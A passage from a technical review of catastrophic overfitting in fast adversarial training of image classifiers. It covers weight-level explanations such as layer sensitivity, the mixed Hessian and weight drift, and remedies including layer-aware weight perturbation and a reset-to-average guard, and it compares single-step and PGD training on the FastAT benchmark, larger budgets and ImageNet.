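All of these experiments used convolutional networks to classify images, so they do not show whether collapse takes the same form in vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, or in networks for text or sound.

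## Collapse as movement of the weights, 2024 to 2026

When a robust network collapses from one epoch to the next, its architecture and training images stay the same but its weights change. Some researchers have looked for the cause in the weights, asking which ones change, how quickly, and why further training usually fails to reverse the change.

### Sensitive early layers

Lin, Yu and colleagues, who had earlier proposed the penalty on abnormal adversarial examples, compared the layers of a collapsing network in *Layer-Aware Analysis of Catastrophic Overfitting* (2024). They trained a PreAct ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with FGSM-RS at 16/255. When the network was most robust, during the collapse and afterwards, they added small random changes to the weights of layer 1, 5, 9, 13 or 17 and measured how much the loss changed.

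At peak robustness, the loss barely moved, and the early layers were the least sensitive. As the collapse began, the early layers became sensitive first, while the later layers changed little. After the collapse, the early layers were the most sensitive.

The group also computed the singular values of each layer's filters, which measure how strongly the layer can amplify particular patterns in its input. These values were fairly even before the collapse, but afterwards a few were much larger than the rest, and the large values in the early layers had nearly tripled.

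To find out what the collapsed network depended on, they set some of its weights to zero and tested it again:

- **Random weights in layers 1 to 5:** as they removed more, accuracy under FGSM fell from 26% to 6%, while accuracy under PGD rose slightly.
- **The smallest weights in layers 1 to 5:** removing them had almost no effect.
- **The largest 10% of weights in layers 1 to 5:** accuracy under FGSM fell by 22 points, and accuracy under PGD rose to 2.65%.
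- **The largest weights in layers 14 to 17:** removing them had much less effect.

Lin and colleagues concluded that the network had formed "pseudo-robust shortcuts", large weights in the early layers that resist the one-step attack without making the network robust. This agrees with an earlier finding by He and colleagues that removing one channel from a collapsed network's first layer nearly eliminated its accuracy under FGSM.

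The removal test is good evidence that large early weights provide the resistance to FGSM, but weaker evidence for the group's stronger claim that these weights trigger the collapse. The group removed the weights only after the collapse, and accuracy under PGD recovered only to 2.65%.

### Perturbing the weights as well as the images

The group's remedy, Layer-Aware Adversarial Weight Perturbation or LAP, disturbs the early layers throughout training so that the network can't settle on a shortcut. For each batch it works as follows:

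1. Run one forward and one backward pass, and keep the gradients for both the images and the weights.
2. Compute the one-step image perturbation as usual.
3. Move the weights of each layer a small distance in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Compute the loss on the perturbed images with the perturbed weights, and take the ordinary training step from there.

For layer l of L, the weight perturbation is

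$$\nu_l=\lambda_l\,\|w_l\|\,\frac{\nabla_{w_l}\ell}{\|\nabla_{w_l}\ell\|},\qquad \lambda_l=\beta\left(1-\left(\frac{\ln l}{\ln(L+1)}\right)^{\gamma}\right)$$

with γ = 0.3. For FGSM-RS at 16/255 the group used β = 0.05. With 17 layers, the first layer then moves by 5% of the length of its weights, the fifth by 0.8% and the last by 0.03%. The network keeps these changes, so they accumulate over many batches.

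The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracy under AutoAttack after 30 epochs:

| Training method | 8/255 | 12/255 | 16/255 | 32/255 | Seconds per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM-RS | 42.88% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 11.0 |
| FGSM-RS + LAP | 43.14% | 26.04% | 15.69% | 8.04% | 11.8 |
| N-FGSM | 44.21% | 30.25% | 18.58% | 0.00% | 11.0 |
| N-FGSM + LAP | 44.97% | 30.60% | 19.55% | 8.85% | 11.8 |
| GradAlign | 44.76% | 29.88% | 19.07% | 6.71% | 36.1 |
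| PGD-10 | 46.37% | 33.13% | 21.98% | 10.88% | 59.1 |

LAP prevented the collapse at every budget and took about 7% more time. But N-FGSM alone did better than FGSM-RS with LAP at 12/255 and 16/255, so stronger noise on the images helped more than perturbing the weights. LAP made a large difference to N-FGSM only at 32/255, where clean accuracy was 29%. LAP also needed a separate β for each method and budget, with values from 0.001 to 0.48.

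Further tests at 16/255 show which parts of LAP matter. An older method, adversarial weight perturbation, does not carry its weight changes over to the next batch, and training with it collapsed. Keeping the changes but applying them without LAP's layer schedule prevented the collapse, though clean accuracy was only 30.00%, against 64.83% for LAP. Perturbing the first layer alone was not enough. Random weight changes that followed LAP's schedule also prevented the collapse, with 11.22% accuracy under AutoAttack against LAP's 15.69%. Because the perturbation doesn't need to target particular shortcuts, the tests support the shortcut explanation less strongly.

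The paper also gives a theoretical limit on LAP's error on new data, but the limit is too loose to be useful. It includes the term

$$4\sqrt{\frac1n\left(\sum_{l}\frac{1}{2\lambda_l^2}+\ln\frac{2n}{\delta}\right)}$$

where n is the number of training images and δ here is the probability that the limit fails. With the settings above and 50,000 images, the last layer alone makes this term larger than 40. A ten-class network that assigns equal probabilities to all classes has a loss of only 2.3.

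The doctoral thesis *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (Lin, 2025) discusses the shortcuts alongside abnormal adversarial examples and the broader idea that networks "over-memorise" particular training patterns. On this view, over-memorisation underlies ordinary, robust and catastrophic overfitting. The idea doesn't by itself explain why only catastrophic overfitting happens so suddenly.

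### Kernels and shortcuts

*Rethinking Adversarial Training with Neural Tangent Kernel* (2023) had already compared how robust and non-robust networks learn. The neural tangent kernel of two images is the dot product of the network's weight gradients for them, which measures how much a weight update on one image changes the output for the other. Networks trained with FGSM had very different kernels from those trained with PGD, and fell into the same group as ordinarily trained networks. The paper attributes this to shortcut features that one-step attacks put into the training examples and that do not generalise to test images. As support, it reports that changing the data augmentation in a method that normally avoids robust overfitting made the network overfit in a similar way to an FGSM-trained one.

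The part about generalisation needs care, because a collapsed network does stay accurate on test images that FGSM has perturbed.

### The mixed Hessian

*A Training-Dynamics View of Catastrophic Overfitting*, a paper at the ICML machine-learning conference in 2026, attributes the collapse to rapid growth of the mixed Hessian. This matrix has one row for each weight and one column for each pixel value:

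$$M_{ij}=\frac{\partial^2 \ell}{\partial\theta_i\,\partial x_j}$$

The Hessian in the earlier explanations describes how the image gradient changes as the image moves. The mixed Hessian M describes how that gradient changes with the weights, so a weight update Δθ changes it by about MᵀΔθ. M also gives the effect of a perturbation on training, because perturbing the image by δ changes the weight gradient by about Mδ.

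Suppose the loss gradient for a pixel value is +0.02 and an update changes one weight by −0.001. If the matching entry of M is 1, the gradient falls to 0.019 and FGSM still moves the pixel by +8/255. If the entry is 100, the gradient falls to −0.08 and FGSM moves the pixel by −8/255.

The definition also shows how single-step training could weaken its own attack. Training on x + δ with a learning rate η moves the weights by about −η(∇θℓ + Mδ), where ∇θℓ is the weight gradient on the clean image. FGSM expects its step to raise the loss by δᵀg, where g is the image gradient. The update changes this expected rise by about

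$$-\,\eta\,(M\delta)^{\top}\nabla_\theta\ell\;-\;\eta\,\|M\delta\|_2^2 .$$

The second term always reduces the expected rise. Adversarial training aims for a moderate reduction, since it makes the attack less damaging. But the term grows with the square of M, so a tenfold increase in M makes it a hundred times larger. One update could then reverse much of the image gradient, and the next FGSM step would point the wrong way. PGD depends much less on the gradient at its starting point.

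The paper's remedy is a penalty based on the KL divergence, which measures how far one set of class probabilities is from another. For example, the divergence of (0.9, 0.1) from (0.6, 0.4) is 0.23. According to the paper, single-step training with this penalty consistently matches or exceeds the robustness of multi-step training, and the penalty also improves multi-step training. The significance of these results depends on the multi-step baseline, because weight averaging alone added about six points to PGD training in Pan and Yao's benchmark.

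Rapid growth of M is nearly a restatement of the collapse. Andriushchenko and Flammarion had already found that the image gradient becomes misaligned within an epoch, and a gradient that changes so much over a few hundred weight updates implies large mixed derivatives. Preventing the collapse with a penalty doesn't show what caused it either, since penalties that compare a network's outputs can act in several ways. This penalty also improves multi-step training, which doesn't normally collapse, and that suggests it does more than prevent collapse.

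### Weight drift, batch by batch

Pan followed the weights themselves through a collapse. The test case was plain FGSM training of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, under the protocol of Pan and Yao's benchmark. Collapse came between epochs 19 and 21 in three runs. Every 100 batches, Pan saved the current weights w and their running average w̄, which changes after each batch according to

$$\bar w \leftarrow 0.9995\,\bar w + 0.0005\,w .$$

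Weights from 2,000 batches ago still count for about 37% as much as the current ones, so the average changes slowly.

The network's batch-normalisation layers rescale its internal signals using stored statistics, which do not suit the averaged weights. An averaged network with the old statistics classifies no better than chance, so Pan recomputed the statistics on 4,096 training images before each test.

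Between two checkpoints 100 batches apart, the current network's accuracy under PGD-10 fell from 44% to 11%, while its accuracy on clean images rose from 73% to 80%. The cosine between the training attack's direction and a PGD direction fell from 0.82 to 0.00. The averaged network's accuracy under PGD-10 stayed between 44% and 46% throughout, and its cosine stayed between 0.75 and 0.83.

Checkpoints every 25 batches showed that robustness fell over 75 batches. When Pan measured every 50 batches, the cosine between the two attack directions, which is related to gradient alignment, declined from 0.79 to 0.32 over 200 to 300 batches before robustness fell. This warning period was longer than the roughly 50 batches in the SORA experiment, and the decline supports the view that the one-step attack fails first. Statistics based on measurements once per epoch gave no reliable warning, signalling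 only 3 of 11 collapses in the benchmark's runs.

Some images lost their protection earlier than others. Pan attacked the same 1,000 validation images at every checkpoint and counted an image as lost when the attack succeeded at three checkpoints in a row. About 16% of the initially robust images were lost at least 100 batches before the median one. On these images, the correct class tended to have only a small lead over the next class. A second, independently trained run lost the images in a similar order (rank correlation 0.48).

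### A flat path for the training loss

To see why training doesn't undo the change, Pan tested networks on the straight line between the averaged weights and the current ones:

$$w(\alpha)=\bar w+\alpha\,(w-\bar w)$$

Pan followed the line from the average network (α = 0) to the current network (α = 1) for twelve pairs of checkpoints, six from before the collapse and six from after it, and recomputed the training attack at every point. The training loss stayed within 7.5% of its level along every line. On the lines from after the collapse, accuracy under PGD-10 fell by 69% to 77% of its value, mostly beyond α = 0.6 to 0.8. Pan calls such directions blind. The training loss hardly changes along them, so its gradient barely pushes the weights back towards the robust network.

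In terms of the mixed Hessian, a blind direction could be one in which MᵀΔθ is large but the loss gradient along Δθ is small. Moving the weights in that direction would change the attack's direction but not the loss. This link is a conjecture, because Pan did not measure the mixed Hessian.

The 7.5% figure probably makes the training loss look flatter than it is. The protocol uses label smoothing of 0.4, which trains the network towards less than full confidence in the correct class. If the smoothing spreads 40% of the weight evenly over the ten classes, the loss can't fall below about 1.44, while guessing gives 2.30. A 7.5% change in a loss of 1.9 would be about 0.14, or a sixth of that range. The contrast with robustness is still large.

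Training sometimes recovers from collapse, so the claim that it cannot is also too strong as a general rule. Li and colleagues saw an FGSM-RS run regain its robustness within a few batches, and Kim and colleagues saw one recover after more than 20 epochs.

Pan also gives an informal argument for why the average stays robust. Pan treats the drift as noise with no persistent direction, and states that the squared length of the drift grows in proportion to the number of updates T while that of its average shrinks in proportion to 1/T. These can't both hold for the same drift. If every update adds an independent random step, the plain average of all positions has about a third of the squared length of the latest position, so both squared lengths grow in proportion to T. The squared length of the average shrinks as 1/T only if the positions themselves are independent, and then the drift does not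 grow. The average should therefore lag behind the drift and eventually follow it.

The benchmark's runs are more consistent with a lag between the collapse of the current weights and that of the averaged weights. On CIFAR-10, the current weights collapsed in 11 runs. The averaged weights also collapsed in 4 of these, 6 to 24 epochs later, but did not collapse by the end of training in the other 7. On CIFAR-100, the averaged weights collapsed in all 9 runs that Pan could recover, 1 to 29 epochs after the current weights did.

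### Early or late layers

Pan compared the weights before and after a collapse and found that eight convolutional weight arrays, all in the last two of the network's four stages, accounted for 58% of the total squared change. Those two stages hold more than 90% of a ResNet-18's weights, so the earlier layers probably changed more per weight. The result therefore may not contradict the finding that early layers are affected most.

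Restoring the most-changed arrays, which held the top 20% of the squared change, to their earlier values raised validation accuracy under PGD-10 from 4.3% to only 13.3%, compared with 40.9% before the collapse. The damage therefore seems to be spread through the network, which fits Zhao and colleagues' finding that retraining only the first layers was the least reliable repair. Large early weights may be responsible for the resistance to FGSM, while many other weights contribute to the loss of real robustness.

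### Resetting the weights to their average

If the average of the weights is still robust when the current weights collapse, training can continue from the average. The benchmark protocol already measures accuracy under PGD-10 on 1,000 validation images after every epoch. Pan's rule, called the guard, replaces the current weights with their average when this accuracy is more than 8 points below its best value so far. The guard resets the weights at most five times, with at least three epochs between resets.

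The threshold of 8 points came from earlier runs. Over 600 epochs of healthy training, validation accuracy never fell more than 6.5 points below its best. In the first abnormal epoch of every observed collapse it fell at least 9.6 points. One experiment shows how much a late reset costs. Two runs with the same random seed were identical up to epoch 18:

| Threshold | What happened | Final accuracy under AutoAttack |
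|---|---|---|
| 8 points | Reset after the first abnormal epoch | 50.61% |
| 10 points | Reset one epoch later, when the average had already deteriorated | 7.94% |

Setting the threshold too low does little harm. At 3 points, the guard triggered two to five unnecessary resets per run, and final accuracy stayed between 49.90% and 50.54%.

A control run reset the weights at epoch 18 without using collapse detection and reached 49.99%, so the reset alone was enough to rescue the network. Pulling the weights gently towards their average throughout training worked in four of five runs, but a stronger pull ruined training.

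### The base method and its scores

Pan built the guard on a method other than plain FGSM training. The method combines the loss on clean images with two penalties on the difference between clean and perturbed outputs, one like GAT's and one using NuAT's nuclear norm. It needs three forward passes per batch, and a run takes 1.05 hours, compared with 0.7 to 0.8 for the strongest fast methods and about 2 for PGD training. The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255. Tiny-ImageNet is a set of small photographs in 200 classes.

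| Training method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base method with guard | 50.45 ± 0.20% | 27.15 ± 0.04% | 20.47 ± 0.11% |
| NuAT | 50.10 ± 0.18% | 14.41 ± 3.29% | 10.20 ± 0.44% |
| LIET | 49.99 ± 0.15% | 26.64 ± 0.13% | 19.88 ± 0.09% |
| PGD training | 44.33 ± 0.08% | 21.44 ± 0.23% | 17.04 ± 0.08% |
| PGD training, weight averaging | 50.49 ± 0.15% | 26.90 ± 0.17% | 19.77 ± 0.16% |

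These are the best single-step results in the comparison, but the guard contributed little to the lead. It never activated in the CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet runs in the table, so those scores come from the base method. Pan tuned the penalties separately for each dataset, apparently using AutoAttack scores on the test set, which favours the method when the margins are half a point. Under PGD-50 on CIFAR-10, LIET scored higher, at 55.97% against 54.63%.

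On CIFAR-10 the base method collapsed in two of four runs without the guard and in none of four with it. However, the guard fired in only one of those four runs, three times according to the paper's text and four according to its table of runs. Seed 1 collapsed without the guard and reached 50.40% with it, although the guard never fired. Pan notes that adding measurements changes the random numbers and therefore which seeds collapse. That probably explains seed 1, which would leave one run in which the guard prevented a collapse. Pan also calculates that four runs without a collapse are compatible with a true collapse rate as high as 53%.

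The guard fails on plain FGSM training, the method on which Pan measured the drift. Plain FGSM with the guard reached 38.34%, about the same as the benchmark's own FGSM result with weight averaging. Without the limits on resets, the guard fired 68 times in 100 epochs, each time returning the weights to an average that was itself deteriorating. Pan attributes this to a persistent direction in the drift of plain FGSM training, which the base method's penalties suppress. If so, Pan measured a biased drift but the guard works on an unbiased one, so its success is only indirect evidence for the drift explanation of collapse. Pan's single-author preprint doesn't include the same batch-by-batch measurements for the base method.

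The signal the guard relies on also failed to detect one collapse. An unguarded network kept 59.2% accuracy under PGD-10 on validation images and a healthy cosine of 0.854 to the end of training. On test images, its accuracy under PGD-50 was 25.6%, and its clean accuracy was 92.6%, far above the roughly 80% typical of a robust network. Pan concludes that the network had memorised the validation distribution. Gradient masking that defeats ten steps but not fifty could also explain the gap, since the two robust accuracies come from attacks of different strength. Running PGD-50 on the validation images would distinguish the two explanations.

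## When single-step training matches multi-step training

At a perturbation budget of 8/255, the best single-step methods come within half a percentage point of PGD training's accuracy under AutoAttack on three datasets of small images, and take between a third and two-fifths of the time. Coming this close requires a remedy for catastrophic overfitting and a good choice of final weights, and the gap widens at larger budgets and on some datasets. Much of the disagreement over whether single-step training matches PGD training comes from which PGD-trained network is used for comparison, as it did when Wong and colleagues claimed a match in 2020.

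### The FastAT Benchmark

Pan and Yao argue that public leaderboards cannot settle the question, because the entries use different networks and training schedules. Some also train on hundreds of millions of generated images. For their benchmark, released in April 2026, they rewrote 19 fast methods and two versions of PGD training in one codebase and ran them all under the same conditions:

- a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and a PreAct ResNet-18 for Tiny-ImageNet
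- 100 epochs in batches of 128, with a learning rate that rises to a maximum and then falls
- a budget of 8/255 for training and testing
- no images beyond the original training set
- three runs per method, with random seeds 0, 1 and 2.

They set aside 1,000 training images for validation, or 2,000 for Tiny-ImageNet. After training, they kept the saved copy of the network with the highest validation accuracy under PGD-10. They tested it with PGD of up to 50 steps, AutoAttack and a second strong attack called CR, and recorded training time and peak memory.

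Pan and Yao state that every method uses weight averaging and label smoothing, but their tables list PGD training both with and without averaging. The single-step results seem to include averaging, since Pan later said that it rescued the benchmark's plain FGSM result. Pan and Yao do not give the number of attack steps in their PGD training. That training took 3.5 times as long as FGSM training, closer to the ratio of 4 expected for PGD-7 than to the 5.5 expected for PGD-10.

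### Results on CIFAR-10

The table gives averages over three seeds, with the standard deviation for AutoAttack:

| Training method | Clean accuracy | PGD-50 | AutoAttack | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 69.17% | 42.49% | 37.28 ± 0.30% | 1,996 |
| FGSM-RS | 77.66% | 48.27% | 43.09 ± 5.33% | 1,902 |
| N-FGSM | 78.59% | 53.07% | 47.77 ± 0.41% | 1,941 |
| GradAlign | 79.39% | 52.87% | 47.99 ± 0.62% | 5,612 |
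| NuAT | 80.98% | 54.63% | 50.10 ± 0.18% | 2,937 |
| LIET | 80.68% | 55.97% | 49.99 ± 0.15% | 2,605 |
| PGD | 85.35% | 46.31% | 44.33 ± 0.08% | 6,954 |
| PGD, weight averaging | 82.36% | 54.17% | 50.49 ± 0.15% | 7,027 |

The robust accuracy of LIET and NuAT was 0.5 and 0.4 points below that of averaged PGD. Those gaps are larger than the variation between seeds, so averaged PGD is probably slightly more robust. It was also 1.4 to 1.7 points more accurate on clean images. But LIET took only 37% as long to train, and few people would train for nearly three times as long for such a small gain.

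The ranking of methods depends on the test attack. Under PGD-50, LIET leads averaged PGD by 1.8 points. Under AutoAttack, LIET drops 6.0 points and averaged PGD drops 3.7, which reverses the order. SSAT drops far more, from 51.46% to 38.33%. Comparing methods only under PGD would therefore favour some single-step methods.

The fastest method was FGSM-RS-CS, a variant of FGSM-RS designed to make training converge more smoothly. It reached 48.64% accuracy under AutoAttack after 1,824 seconds of training, about a quarter as long as averaged PGD took.

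### Do single-step methods surpass PGD?

Pan and Yao conclude that well-designed single-step methods can match or surpass PGD training with much less computation. This is clearly true for PGD without weight averaging, since 14 of the 19 fast methods beat its 44.33% on CIFAR-10 and free training tied with it. But none of the 19 beat PGD with weight averaging on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100, and LIET's lead over it on Tiny-ImageNet was only 0.11 points, within the variation between seeds.

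Weight averaging raised PGD's accuracy under AutoAttack by 6.2 points on CIFAR-10, 5.5 on CIFAR-100 and 2.7 on Tiny-ImageNet. On CIFAR-10 it added about 1% to the training time. The single-step methods that surpass PGD used weight averaging but were compared with PGD trained without it.

In comparisons that treat both methods alike, PGD leads N-FGSM by a similar margin. In the 30-epoch runs by Lin and colleagues, which apparently did not use averaging, PGD-10 beat N-FGSM by 2.2 points under AutoAttack. In the benchmark, where both methods used averaging, PGD led by 2.7 points. N-FGSM appears to beat PGD only when N-FGSM uses averaging and PGD does not.

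Averaged PGD is also not the strongest possible multi-step baseline. The benchmark includes no other multi-step method, such as TRADES, and uses the same label smoothing and learning-rate schedule for every method. PGD training and some of the single-step methods might do better with settings chosen for them.

Pan is also the first author of the LIET paper and of the work that introduced FGSM-UAP, and Yao is a co-author of both, so the people who rewrote the competing methods also had their own methods in the comparison. This doesn't make the results wrong, and the code is public. The main finding does not depend on LIET. FGSM-PGI, which a different group developed, reached 49.89% on CIFAR-10, 26.29% on CIFAR-100 and 19.55% on Tiny-ImageNet, each within 0.4 points of LIET.

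### CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet

The two harder datasets separate the methods more clearly. Accuracy is under AutoAttack and time is in seconds:

| Training method | CIFAR-100 | Time | Tiny-ImageNet | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 16.62 ± 0.54% | 2,072 | 14.87 ± 3.77% | 8,109 |
| FGSM-RS | 21.42 ± 2.24% | 2,066 | 16.33 ± 0.67% | 8,129 |
| N-FGSM | 24.86 ± 0.46% | 2,063 | 18.79 ± 0.08% | 8,163 |
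| GradAlign | 25.37 ± 0.14% | 5,613 | 17.87 ± 0.19% | 35,944 |
| NuAT | 14.41 ± 3.29% | 3,092 | 10.20 ± 0.44% | 15,309 |
| LIET | 26.64 ± 0.13% | 2,344 | 19.88 ± 0.09% | 11,463 |
| PGD | 21.44 ± 0.23% | 6,724 | 17.04 ± 0.08% | 28,575 |
| PGD, weight averaging | 26.90 ± 0.17% | 7,015 | 19.77 ± 0.16% | 28,573 |

LIET again matches averaged PGD under AutoAttack, but its clean accuracy is lower, at 50.47% against 57.62% on CIFAR-100 and 44.80% against 48.07% on Tiny-ImageNet. FGSM-PGI is arguably the closer match. On CIFAR-100 it trails averaged PGD by 0.6 points under AutoAttack and 1.0 points on clean images. However, it needs more memory because it stores perturbations, using 18.57 GB on Tiny-ImageNet compared with 4.61 GB for LIET.

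On Tiny-ImageNet, GradAlign took 26% longer than averaged PGD and was less robust, so there is no reason to use it there. N-FGSM came within a point of averaged PGD's robust accuracy and took 29% as long, without storing perturbations or adding a penalty term.

Pan and Yao report broadly the same rankings across datasets, but NuAT is a large exception. It was the most robust fast method on CIFAR-10 and the least robust in the benchmark's tables for the other two datasets. The strength of its penalty may be the cause. When Pan used a similar penalty in a different method, the strength that worked on CIFAR-10 gave 11.2% on CIFAR-100, while a weaker setting gave 27.15%, slightly above averaged PGD's 26.90%. A benchmark that reuses each method's settings from one dataset on another partly measures how well those settings transfer.

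### Why plain FGSM scores 37%

Plain FGSM training scored 37.28% under AutoAttack in the benchmark, although it collapses at around epoch 20 of 100 under this protocol.

Two parts of the protocol hide the collapse. The averaged weights stay robust for longer than the current ones, as Pan measured. The selection rule then keeps the checkpoint that did best under PGD-10 on validation images, which is a form of early stopping. The FGSM network's clean accuracy of 69.17% is about ten points lower than N-FGSM's, as expected for a network that missed most of its training. It is close to the 71.14% that Wong and colleagues got by stopping FGSM training at the collapse.

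The benchmark's FGSM score therefore comes from the best checkpoint of an unstable run, and the final weights would often have no robustness at all. Selecting that checkpoint also requires a multi-step attack. Ten attack steps on 1,000 images take about 10,000 forward and backward passes per epoch, which adds roughly a tenth to the approximately 98,000 passes in an epoch of FGSM training.

Selecting checkpoints by their PGD-10 accuracy can fail. Pan describes a collapsed checkpoint that had 43.2% accuracy on validation images under PGD-10 and 7.5% on test images under AutoAttack. The cosine between its training attack and a PGD attack was only 0.055, so selecting by validation accuracy multiplied by this cosine would have rejected it. The same check would have missed Pan's other collapsed network, whose cosine stayed normal.

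### What the spread over seeds reveals

ELLE's average under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 is 32.46%, with a standard deviation of 25.27 points. An average like this does not describe any typical run. If two of three runs score a and the third scores b, the standard deviation is

$$\frac{|a-b|}{\sqrt 3}$$

so the averages and deviations can give a rough idea of the individual runs. Assuming that two ELLE runs did about equally well and the third did worse, the scores would be:

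| Attack | Two better runs | Worse run |
|---|---|---|
| PGD-10 | 52.7% | 46.7% |
| PGD-50 | 52.3% | 37.0% |
| CR | 47.1% | 25.0% |
| AutoAttack | 47.1% | 3.3% |

This is a reconstruction from summary figures, and the two better runs may not have been equal. If one run had been good and two bad, the good run would have needed to score about 62% under AutoAttack, far higher than any method in the benchmark. In the reconstruction, the worse run would look reasonably robust to PGD-10, the attack used to choose checkpoints, but have almost no robustness to AutoAttack. Pan observed the same kind of failure directly.

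The same calculation for FGSM-RS gives two runs at about 46% and one at about 37%, close to the plain FGSM score. The 37% run may have collapsed early, with checkpoint selection saving a model from before the collapse. In the 30-epoch runs by de Jorge and colleagues, FGSM-RS varied by only 0.18 points between seeds under PGD-50-10, so the longer schedule probably made the method less reliable.

A small spread between runs is not always a good sign. NuAT's AutoAttack score on Tiny-ImageNet varied by only 0.44 points because all three runs did badly. On CIFAR-100, its clean accuracy varied by 14.39 points, so at least one run went badly wrong.

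Three seeds are also too few to show that a method is stable. A method that collapsed in 63% of runs would still avoid collapse in all three about 5% of the time. The low variation of LIET, FGSM-PGI and averaged PGD on all three datasets is better evidence than any single result, but it doesn't rule out occasional collapses.

### Larger budgets and SVHN

The benchmark tests only one budget and does not include SVHN, where single-step methods do worst. De Jorge and colleagues trained N-FGSM and PGD-10 at budgets up to 16/255, for 30 epochs on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and 15 on SVHN. The table gives accuracy under PGD-50-10 and the number of points by which PGD-10 led:

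| Budget | N-FGSM, CIFAR-10 | PGD-10, CIFAR-10 | Lead, CIFAR-10 | Lead, CIFAR-100 | Lead, SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 79.43% | 79.47% | 0.04 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| 4/255 | 67.09% | 68.29% | 1.20 | 1.09 | 2.23 |
| 6/255 | 56.62% | 58.85% | 2.23 | 1.59 | 5.48 |
| 8/255 | 48.12% | 51.33% | 3.21 | 2.09 | 8.32 |
| 10/255 | 41.56% | 45.02% | 3.46 | 1.94 | 10.95 |
| 12/255 | 36.43% | 39.93% | 3.50 | 2.25 | 11.52 |
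| 14/255 | 32.11% | 36.02% | 3.91 | 2.39 | not tested |
| 16/255 | 27.67% | 32.22% | 4.55 | 2.25 | not tested |

At a perturbation budget of 2/255, the two methods are equally robust on CIFAR-10. Plain FGSM training matches them at 79.35%, so no remedy for catastrophic overfitting is needed at that budget. As the budget grows, the gap between the two methods widens on CIFAR-10 and SVHN but levels off at about two points on CIFAR-100. Even there, the gap keeps growing relative to the scores, because all the scores fall.

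On SVHN at 8/255, N-FGSM and PGD-10 have almost the same clean accuracy (89.56% and 89.67%), so a different trade-off between clean and robust accuracy does not explain the 8.3-point gap in robust accuracy. N-FGSM did not collapse in these runs, so preventing collapse, though necessary, is not enough to match multi-step training.

De Jorge and colleagues suggest that the gap widens with the perturbation budget because the space of possible perturbations grows rapidly, and several steps can explore it more thoroughly than one. The gap was also larger with a wide network on CIFAR-10, where PGD-10 led by 7.49 points at 16/255, compared with 4.55 for the smaller network.

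N-FGSM is not the most robust single-step method at 8/255, so these figures may overstate the gap for newer methods. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, N-FGSM's accuracy rose to 51.80% with the GAT penalty and 51.12% with the NuAT penalty, about the same as PGD-10. At 16/255, both combinations were still 3 to 4 points behind PGD-10.

### Schedule length

Longer training gives single-step methods more time to collapse and all methods more time to overfit robustly. In the long runs by de Jorge and colleagues, GradAlign needed a penalty strength of 0.632 instead of 0.2 to avoid collapse. Its robust accuracy still fell from a peak of 47.86% to 36.17%, about as much as N-FGSM lost to robust overfitting. Both methods peaked within 0.4 points of their results from 30-epoch training, so the longer schedule brought almost no improvement.

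PGD training has the same problem. Without averaging, the benchmark's PGD networks reached 44.33% accuracy under AutoAttack after 100 epochs, 2 points lower than Lin and colleagues reported for PGD-10 after 30 epochs. The networks and the number of attack steps may differ slightly, but a long run without averaging appears to make PGD a weaker baseline. A paper that trains its own single-step method on a suitable schedule and PGD on an unsuitable one can therefore report a match that would not appear if both methods used the same schedule, whichever one it was.

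### How many steps large-scale training uses

The evidence so far concerns small images, on which PGD training takes hours. On ImageNet, researchers have mostly reduced the number of steps to between one and three. *Adversarial Training* (2024), a survey, lists 13 robust ImageNet networks. Four of them used one attack step in training, three used two and six used three. The table shows six of the networks:

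| Network | Parameters (millions) | Epochs | Attack steps | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 25 | 100 | 1 | 67.4% | 35.5% |
| ConvNeXt-T | 28.6 | 110 | 1 | 71.6% | 44.4% |
| Wide-ResNet-50-2 | 68.9 | 100 | 3 | 68.8% | 38.1% |
| ViT-B/16 | 87 | 300 | 2 | 76.6% | 53.5% |
| Swin-B | 88 | 300 | 3 | 76.2% | 56.2% |
| ConvNeXt-L with ConvStem | 198 | 250 | 3 | 78.2% | 59.4% |

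The most robust networks used two or three steps, but they were also the largest and often trained the longest, so we can't tell from the table how much the extra steps helped. Network design seems to matter more than the number of steps. ConvNeXt-T trained with one step was 6.3 points more robust than Wide-ResNet-50-2, which had more than twice as many parameters and used three steps. The figures date from October 2024, and later practice may differ.

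Five years earlier, *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale* (2019) used 30 steps to train a ResNet-152 on ImageNet. The budget was 16/255 and each step changed a pixel value by 1/255, so an attack starting from the original image needed at least 16 steps to reach the limit. The usual ImageNet budget is now 4/255, which two or three larger steps can cover.

The main reason to use few steps is to save computation. *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (2018), which reports the first PGD training on ImageNet, estimates the total time as the time for ordinary training multiplied by the number of attack steps. If we also count the pass that updates the weights, 300 epochs with three steps take as much computation as 1,200 ordinary epochs or 109 epochs of PGD-10 training.

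The extra steps also help less at the smaller budget. In de Jorge and colleagues' CIFAR-10 runs at 4/255, PGD-2 reached 67.62%, 0.7 points below PGD-10, with about a quarter of the passes. But two steps don't always prevent collapse. On SVHN at 8/255, the group's PGD-2 networks averaged 20.68%, with a standard deviation of 18.56 points, while N-FGSM reached 45.63%.

*Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* (2023) trains with a two-step attack. It starts from a network already trained on clean ImageNet images, because adversarial training from random weights can fail completely at this scale, and adds heavy data augmentation. For the medium and large networks, it selects checkpoints with a ten-step attack. The FastAT Benchmark also selects checkpoints with a stronger attack than the one used in training.

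Another way to reduce computation is to attack fewer images rather than take fewer steps. *Scaling Adversarial Training via Data Selection* (2025) still treats PGD as the reference method but questions whether every image contributes equally to robustness. The 2024 survey describes one method that attacks a random share of the images in each epoch and another that picks a subset whose weighted gradients approximate those of the whole dataset. Running PGD-7 on a quarter of the images would take about 2.75 passes per image on average, including the weight update, compared with 2 for FGSM and 8 for PGD-7 on every image. PGD-7 on a subset could therefore approach the speed of FGSM on the full dataset, if the choice of images does not reduce robustness.

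## What the episode shows about training against weak adversaries

Adversarial training on ImageNet now uses one to three attack steps, so it matters in practice how strong a training attack must be. Wong and colleagues proposed in 2020 that defenders need strong adversaries only for testing. Later work supports this under certain conditions, and catastrophic overfitting can occur when those conditions are not met.

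### When one step is enough

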